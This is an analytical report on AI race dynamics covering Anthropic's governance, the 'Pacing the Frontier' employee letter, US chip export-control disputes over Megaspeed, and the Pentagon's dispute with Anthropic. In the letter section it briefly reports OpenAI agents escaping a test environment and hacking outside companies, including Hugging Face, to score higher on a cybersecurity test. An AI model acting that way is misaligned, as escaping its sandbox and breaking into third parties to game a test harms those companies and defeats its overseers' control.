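These terms had a large effect on the first big study. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and taken no payment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have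 unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it doubled its pace might help rivals do the same. But the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. That dependence matters less for verifying a pause than for measuring acceleration. METR could report that a training run had stopped without explaining how the run worked, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would mostly need to know that it had stopped. However, METR cannot order a pause.

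### Founder control and credible promises

Founder control makes Anthropic closer to a unitary actor than OpenAI was in 2023. The same seven people have led it since the start, they are hard to outvote, and their similar stakes give them similar financial interests. Staff can still disagree, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the company's handling of extinction risk. But a model with the founders as its only player would probably have predicted Anthropic's main decisions about speed. It is harder to tell whether investors influenced those decisions, because since 2024 the founders' stated reasons and the investors' interests have mostly favored the same choices.

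Anthropic changed the promise in its scaling policy while its leaders stayed the same, which makes the policy's history useful for the test of a change in leadership. Internal division isn't needed to explain the change, since a single rational actor will also drop a promise once breaking it serves its goals better than keeping it.

Continuity still adds some credibility, because a rival need not fear that new investors will take over next year and reverse a pause, and it can judge the founders by a long record. They held to limits on military use in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, even though this harmed the company considerably. Between 2024 and 2026, they also weakened the promise to pause.

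A promise is often more credible if someone else can stop its maker from breaking it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English crown could borrow more after 1688 because Parliament had gained the power to hold it to its debts. Anthropic's trust could similarly hold the company to its scaling policy if changes to the policy needed the trust's consent instead of just its advice.

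An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a rival with C = 4 is deciding whether to pause, and believes that Anthropic will keep a promise to pause with probability p. Using the earlier payoffs for two equal players, the rival does better by pausing if

0.5p − 0.31(1 − p) ≥ 0.20p − 0.175(1 − p),

which means p must be at least 0.31. If the founders alone can cancel the promise, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they will want to, p is only 0.20 and the rival races. If the trustees must also agree, and there is an independent 80 per cent chance that they will, the promise survives with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The rival then pauses.

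The trustees' judgement would not really be independent, since they would see much the same evidence as the founders and hear much of it from them. If they agreed with the founders every time, p would fall back to 0.20. A trust that had to approve every change could also keep Anthropic paused after a rival had started racing, which is the outcome Kaplan wanted to avoid. The founders have kept the freedom to respond to rivals, which gives rivals less reason to believe their promises to slow down.

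## Employees who act across company lines

Anthropic's founders can outvote their investors, but they still need researchers whom any rival would gladly hire. Many of these researchers were among the 1,134 employees of competing AI companies who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. The statement asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By automated development they meant AI systems doing AI research, which they feared could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

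### The letter and its signatories

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The list of signatories grew quickly. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. A copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 267 anonymous entries, just under a quarter of the total. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI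 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it came out, Notebookcheck reported.

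The signatories were still a small minority of the staff. They made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, according to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which is rough because it takes staff numbers from LinkedIn. More than 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter that brought Altman back, and they had threatened to resign, whereas the 2026 signatories made no threats.

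They also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that they had played down the danger of human extinction and should have asked for the option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

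### What has followed so far

In September, Amodei (2026) borrowed the letter's title for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call.

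Anthropic has since slowed a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

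The letter probably had little to do with this. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September, the faster pace of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, and both would have worried him without the letter. On 28 August, a month after the letter came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

The government has moved more slowly. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter within a week, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The White House later took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not let either country check whether the other has slowed down. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law on pacing might contain.

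### A coalition in a model of firms

A model whose players are firms cannot easily represent a group with members in every firm. Extending the earlier example of two equal companies shows why such a group might matter. Suppose both companies have C = 1. Each gets 0.57 if it races while the other pauses, but only 0.5 if both pause, so both race and each gets 0.275.

Now suppose the staff of one company protest, and the resignations and lost recruits reduce its payoff by 0.1 whenever it races. If its rival pauses, the company now gets 0.47 by racing, which is less than it would get by pausing too. But the rival's staff are not protesting, so the rival will race whatever the company does. Against a racing rival, the company gets 0.175 by racing and 0.06 by pausing, so it races as well. The protest therefore lowers the company's payoff without slowing either company. If the staff of both companies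 protest, however, a mutual pause becomes stable.

A mutual race also remains stable. Each company will pause only if it is about 80 per cent sure that the other will. If the protests reduce each company's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, it needs to be only about 11 per cent sure. A petition that doesn't bind anyone probably can't make a company 80 per cent sure that its rival will pause, which is a good reason to ask for tools that could verify a slowdown.

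A modeller could subtract 0.1 from each company's payoff from racing, but would then have to explain why both payoffs fell in the same week. They fell together because employees talk to one another across company lines. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. In a February letter about military contracts, Google and OpenAI employees had similarly argued that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

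### Whether executives were asking for rules they already wanted

A less flattering interpretation is that the executives used their employees' names to request rules that suited the companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. In early June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

The single-actor model predicts this behaviour quite well. In the example, even a company with C = 1, which would race against a rival that pauses, prefers a mutual pause worth 0.5 to a mutual race worth 0.275. So it has a reason to ask the government to impose a pause on everyone, and to keep racing until the government does. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence of how worried a person is.

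The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the companies "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). In the example, a company that stops alone gets 0.06, so refusing to do so does not show bad faith. Companies may also need the government's help to stop together. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and an OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Still, Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can slow down somewhat without waiting for the others.

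Other critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about why companies want the rules, since executives who sincerely fear AI could still profit from them.

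The executives' version does not fit Meta well. Its chief scientist signed the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The anonymous signatures also suggest that many employees did not feel they were just repeating company policy, though some may have withheld their names to avoid attention from outsiders.

The letter is therefore poor evidence of division at Anthropic and OpenAI, where employees asked for something their leaders also wanted. A model that treats Meta as a single actor would have missed the disagreement there, but there is no sign so far that the disagreement changed Meta's speed.

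### Voice and the Project Maven protest

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but if leaving is too easy, people may not bother to complain. Those who care most are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

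Google's employees protested successfully in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Someone modelling Google as a profit-maximising owner could have predicted this only if they had included how angering the staff would affect profits.

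The protest changed Google's conduct for nearly seven years, but it did not bind Google's rivals, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work, and two of its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

Speaking out can also be risky for individuals. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly, The Hill reported. Two years later, more than 1,000 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about three quarters of them by name. Signing openly was probably easier because some of their bosses had signed too.

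### How Anthropic began

Employees who leave can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after disagreements at OpenAI about how to develop AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that they hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry by showing that careful practices were possible and getting rivals to copy them.

Competition for researchers is part of this plan. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits.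 Amodei is also a founder describing his own strategy, though other companies could confirm or deny his account.

The founders also added a competitor, which weighs against this benefit. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when μ and e both equal 1 and no team knows its own or the others' capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Enmity between the teams would have to fall by a third to bring the risk back to 50 per cent. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a leading company can pull the others towards better practices but also speeds up the field.

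Most race models leave out this effect because they fix the number of players in advance. A modeller who treated OpenAI as one actor in 2020 would have had no reason to expect an internal disagreement to produce Anthropic, one of its strongest rivals. The split probably sped up the race, though its effect on total risk depends on how much of Anthropic's caution other companies have copied.

### The resignations of 2026 and Bengio's call

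Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

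On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had once dismissed the risks, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue work he loved. His experience is a reason to distrust employees who conclude that they do more good by staying.

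When cautious employees leave, a company can become less cautious. Suppose five research leads set a company's speed by majority vote, and their ideal speeds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The vote settles on the median, 0.5. If the two most cautious leads resign, the median rises to 0.7. But if each lead did a fifth of the work, the company can reach only 60 per cent of that speed, or 0.42, until it replaces them. The resignations therefore slow the company at first and speed it up later, unless the replacements are as cautious as the leads who left.

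Employees who stay can also speak with more authority about what happens inside the company. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's account and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Their statements probably made Coxon's warning more credible than another two resignations would have.

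Hirschman was suspicious of this argument for staying. He described American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to ignore. An AI company might likewise listen to its safety researchers' objections and still train the next model on schedule.

The case for leaving seems strongest for someone like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable and whose departure might slow the company. It is weaker for safety researchers, because the company can keep racing without them and with less protection, though some can continue their work elsewhere. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was leaving to join METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators now have employee-like access to Anthropic.

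### Whether researchers are losing their power

Employees' power depends largely on how hard they are to replace. In 2023, Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion on hiring OpenAI's staff, or about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees.

A mass threat to resign would be harder to organise now. The 700 people who signed one at OpenAI in 2023 were nearly the whole company, but they would be less than 7 per cent of its staff listed on LinkedIn in July 2026. The change is smaller than the difference in headcount, because a few dozen senior researchers might still be able to disrupt a training run.

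AI may weaken employees further by doing their work. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Mowshowitz expects employees of AI companies to lose leverage over time, and urges them to organise while they still have it. In the example of the five research leads, if AI systems could immediately do the work of the two who left, the company would go straight from 0.5 to 0.7 without first slowing to 0.42.

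The change may not be gradual, though. If AI does four fifths of a project and the rest needs people with rare skills, the whole project still depends on those people, and losing one could hurt the company more than before. Their power would then collapse only when AI could also do the last fifth. After that, a model with the company's leaders as its only player would fit much better than it did in 2023, because the leaders would no longer need their researchers' consent to race.

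## United States chip export controls and the agencies that fight over them

AI companies need advanced chips, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company. The United States restricts their sale to China. At least five government departments take part in decisions to tighten or relax these restrictions, though each decision would be a move by one side in a model with two countries as its players. In November 2026, a quarrel among the departments became public.

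### Who reviews a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad applies to BIS for a licence, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. President Clinton set this procedure in Executive Order 12981 in 1995, and the current regulations are in BIS's *Part 750*.

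BIS has nine days to refer an application to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. Any department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. When the departments disagree, the dispute can go through three committees before it reaches the president.

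| Committee | How it decides | Time allowed | Who must sign an appeal against the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair decides after considering the departments' views | 14 days | An official whom the Senate has confirmed |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department, writing to the president |

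A losing department has five days to appeal each decision. All these deadlines add up to 90 days, the limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. But the clock stops while BIS checks on the buyer, waits for a foreign government's assurances or negotiates with the applicant. A department that wants to delay a decision can therefore ask for more checks.

The licensing rules favour Commerce because one of its officials chairs the Operating Committee and can approve a sale that the other three departments oppose. Those departments can appeal, but each appeal takes up more of their leaders' time. A defence secretary might write to the president about a huge order of chips, but probably not about dozens of small ones.

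### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The government can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers then need a licence to send the company American technology, and BIS often presumes it will refuse one. The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the list. Its members represent Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in August 2026, a majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

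For example, suppose the five members would list a company once its risk of diverting chips to China reached 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80 per cent respectively. The committee adds the company when the risk reaches 50 per cent, because three members then agree. It removes the company only if the risk falls below 20 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, the outcome depends on whether the company is already on the list, which would not matter to a single official with a fixed threshold. The president could still impose a single threshold, because a department that loses a vote can appeal up to him.

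The voting rule favours adding companies to the list, but the steps before and after the vote can be delayed. Any member may propose a company to the chair, a Commerce official who is responsible for circulating the proposal. The committee must vote within 30 days of circulation, unless every member agrees to wait. The regulation sets no deadline for the chair to circulate a proposal, or for BIS to draft the change to the list after a vote. If the chair did not circulate a proposal, the other departments would have no vote to appeal against.

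Majority voting applies only to the lists. The committee can only recommend new rules, such as a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Commerce normally drafts such rules, so it has more power over them than over which companies are listed.

### The H20, the H200 and the affiliates rule

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China and made it weak enough to satisfy earlier US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and supplies it had already ordered.

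In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD, a rival American chipmaker, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

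Money alone probably didn't motivate these deals. Even $10 billion of H200 sales would bring the government only $2.5 billion, less than a two-thousandth of annual federal spending. Huang argued that selling China weaker chips makes America safer, because China then stays dependent on American technology and has less reason to develop its own. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, say this argument largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. Supporters of tighter controls reply that Chinese companies use the chips to train more powerful AI. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much China would spend on its own chips anyway.

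Trump's announcements did not remove the need for licences. In late 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Other departments still had their 30 days to object, so this pressure would mainly have shortened the steps that Commerce controls. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce came under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

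Commerce had meanwhile introduced and then suspended a restriction on Chinese subsidiaries. A company on the Entity List could get around the controls by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the controls to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a firm and another owned 20 per cent, the rule covered that firm.

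The rule was in force for about six weeks. At the end of October Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, according to the Federal Register (2025). If BIS had then done nothing, the rule would have returned in November 2026 and tightened the controls, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension by two months, which its commerce ministry attributed to the latest trade talks.

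### The standoff over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected it of smuggling some of them into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and in December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of such exports.

The government's investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments described in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of companies it would not sell to. Around the same time, BIS agents checked how Megaspeed was using its chips, but the company stayed off the Entity List.

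Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six unnamed sources, reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversions of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. They reported that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time, while other officials wanted to go ahead.

On 5 November Lutnick met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. The sources told Axios that Bessent asked why Commerce had not acted, especially against Megaspeed, and that the others sided with him. Lutnick seemed to agree, but then muttered that he needed to check with the president. One official said this worried the others because Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to change the president's mind.

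The whole group therefore went to see Trump that afternoon. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, according to the sources, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but the others insisted Trump had already decided.

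A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The account may well be one-sided. Lutnick alone opposed the controls, so most of the people who could describe the meeting had reason to blame him.

Two days after the Axios report, Bessent confirmed the disagreement on the record. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, reported him as saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that Commerce "has the pen". Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took him to mean that only Commerce had the power to act.

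The regulation gives the other departments more power than that. If Treasury had a seat on the committee for this case, Treasury, State and Defense had three of the five votes. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have needed Energy's vote to win, but a tie would have sent the matter up to the next committee. Caputo and Curi do not mention a formal proposal. The three departments may never have made one, perhaps because they expected the president's approval to be enough, or they may have made one that Commerce did not circulate.

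### The November rule and the blacklisting

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after news of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that went beyond Megaspeed. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The rule tightens checks on chip factories abroad and formally ends the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which was never enforced.

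Commerce's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The departments that wanted the controls had apparently taken over the drafting. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), only two weeks after the Oval Office meeting. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce skipped the usual public comments beforehand and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get licences.

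On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Hours earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang after Trump assured it that his return would not threaten national security. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the End-User Review Committee made the decision and that BIS will review licence applications under a presumption of denial. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any of them had done so.

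Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would work because it lacked a footnote often used to make clear that a listing covers foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replied that it was now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made, because other regulations already covered such chips.

### Why the controls took six months

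If Trump gave clear orders that Lutnick ignored, Lutnick's conduct resembles the Navy's in the Cuban missile crisis. But Kennedy had very little time to find out whether his ships had moved, whereas Trump had six months to notice that Megaspeed was missing from a public list. Trump could also have dismissed Lutnick, the kind of power Krasner thought kept officials in line. Instead, he defended Lutnick in public after the quarrel came out, saying he understood both sides and that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China.

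Trump may therefore not have made up his mind. If Lutnick talked him out of each earlier approval in private, Commerce was following the president's latest wishes, and the government lacked stable goals even though its officials carried out their orders faithfully. Officials also seem to have had different ideas of what Trump wanted. Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had agreed to sell China the H200, an improved H100.

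Nvidia's lobbying explains the H20 reversal and the H200 sales well, since Huang had argued for both and Trump largely accepted his argument. It explains the delay over Megaspeed less well. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so it had little to lose directly from the listing, though it may have feared wider controls on its other customers. American companies were also divided over export controls, with OpenAI and other leading AI developers supporting bills in Congress that would restrict China's access to chips.

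The affiliates rule is the case that best fits a deliberate trade strategy. The United States suspended the rule after the truce, and the two countries later extended their concessions in the same week, each by about two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension as part of the truce. Lutnick's warning about a trade war could have been part of the same strategy. However, Greer and Bessent, two of the officials most involved in trade negotiations with China, wanted to act against Megaspeed. Commerce also published the November rule in the week that Trump left for summits in Asia, an odd time if the aim was to keep China calm.

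The criminal investigation may also have contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to hide how much they know from a suspect, but by late 2025 Megaspeed was already answering the accusations in public. None of the arguments Axios attributes to Lutnick concerned the investigation.

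Most likely, Trump was undecided, which left the matter to the department that controlled the drafting. If Treasury had been in charge of the list, he would probably have let it add Megaspeed in May. The scandal then made it much harder for him to delay. Senators demanded answers, and one of them, Pete Ricketts, introduced a bill to force a decision.

A model that treats the United States as a single player could reproduce the delay by making the country almost indifferent between restricting China and keeping the truce. It would have had trouble predicting that the controls would arrive days after a chief executive resigned, because the known facts about China's need for chips had hardly changed. A modeller who knew which department was writing the controls could at least have predicted that they would come late.

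The division slowed the American controls, but its effect on the AI race is less clear. Listing Megaspeed in May would have made little difference to its direct purchases from Nvidia, which had ended a year earlier. The delay probably mattered more for other data centres, where Chinese companies could keep renting advanced chips until the November rule. That would have helped them keep up with American companies, and in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a closer rival makes the leader take less care. If Huang is right about dependence, though, the rented chips also gave China less reason to build its own.

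### What a Chinese planner could infer

Someone planning AI policy in Beijing has to judge from this record whether the United States is determined to hold China back. Their answer depends on whether they treat the American government as one actor.

Suppose the planner starts by giving even odds to two possibilities, that American leaders want to hold China back or that they mainly want to sell chips. A united government that wanted to hold China back might have only a 10 per cent chance of leaving Megaspeed alone for six months, while one that wanted sales might have an 80 per cent chance. A planner who assumes unity and sees six months of inaction would therefore put the chance that America wants to hold China back at

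0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 11 per cent.

If one department can stall, a government whose leaders want to hold China back might still have a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing for six months. Six months of inaction then lowers the planner's estimate that the leaders want to hold China back only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43 per cent. A planner who knew about the quarrel would be much less surprised by the rule of 16 November.

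The November controls are also weak evidence of what Trump wants, because he might have preferred sales and accepted the controls only because of the scandal. The Axios sources described officials arguing about a trade war and Chinese retaliation, but not about losing control of AI, so the planner would learn almost nothing about how high the American government's C is.

The planner could learn more from how quickly Commerce acts. It suspended the affiliates rule within two weeks of the truce, and Kessler reportedly hurried the H200 licences, but the controls on suspected diversion took six months. This suggests that in 2026 an American promise to relax controls was more reliable than a threat to tighten them. Counting on that for long would be risky, because the government abruptly restricted the H20 in April 2025, when Lutnick was already commerce secretary.

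A planner could see that the supply of American chips is unreliable even without knowing who decides in Washington. Between April and December 2025, the US government cut off sales of the H20 to China, restored them, and then offered a much better chip. This weakens Huang's argument for selling to China. Cheap and plentiful American chips might discourage China from developing its own, but only if Chinese companies expect to be able to buy them next year. China's ministries have also restricted purchases of these chips for their own reasons.

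The planner could learn more from a law than from another listing, because a law would be harder for one department to stall or for a president to trade away. In late November several bipartisan export-control bills were on course to be added to the annual defence bill. Ricketts's bill would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime, so Commerce would have gained nothing by waiting.

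## The Pentagon against Anthropic

Some AI race models, such as the one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treat a government and its country's companies almost as a single player. Anthropic seemed to fit this assumption until early 2026. The US military had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In March 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued.

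### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations, in which Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

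On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

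Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Why the Pentagon refused any restriction

Much of the government's case is about who should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban any use of AI it thinks wrong, but neither chose Anthropic's founders, who control the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

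Restrictions can also cause trouble during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander might reasonably worry that the company would object to a later one.

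The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to fail at lawful missions the company thought were wrong. Tests might not reveal this, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not remove the risk, because contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the military.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems. They don't explain why a company that sells boots to the military should stop using Claude for its accounting, as Hegseth's announcement required. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that requirement.

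### What the designations do

Hegseth made two designations under different laws. Federal law allows challenges to the designation under the newer law only in the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

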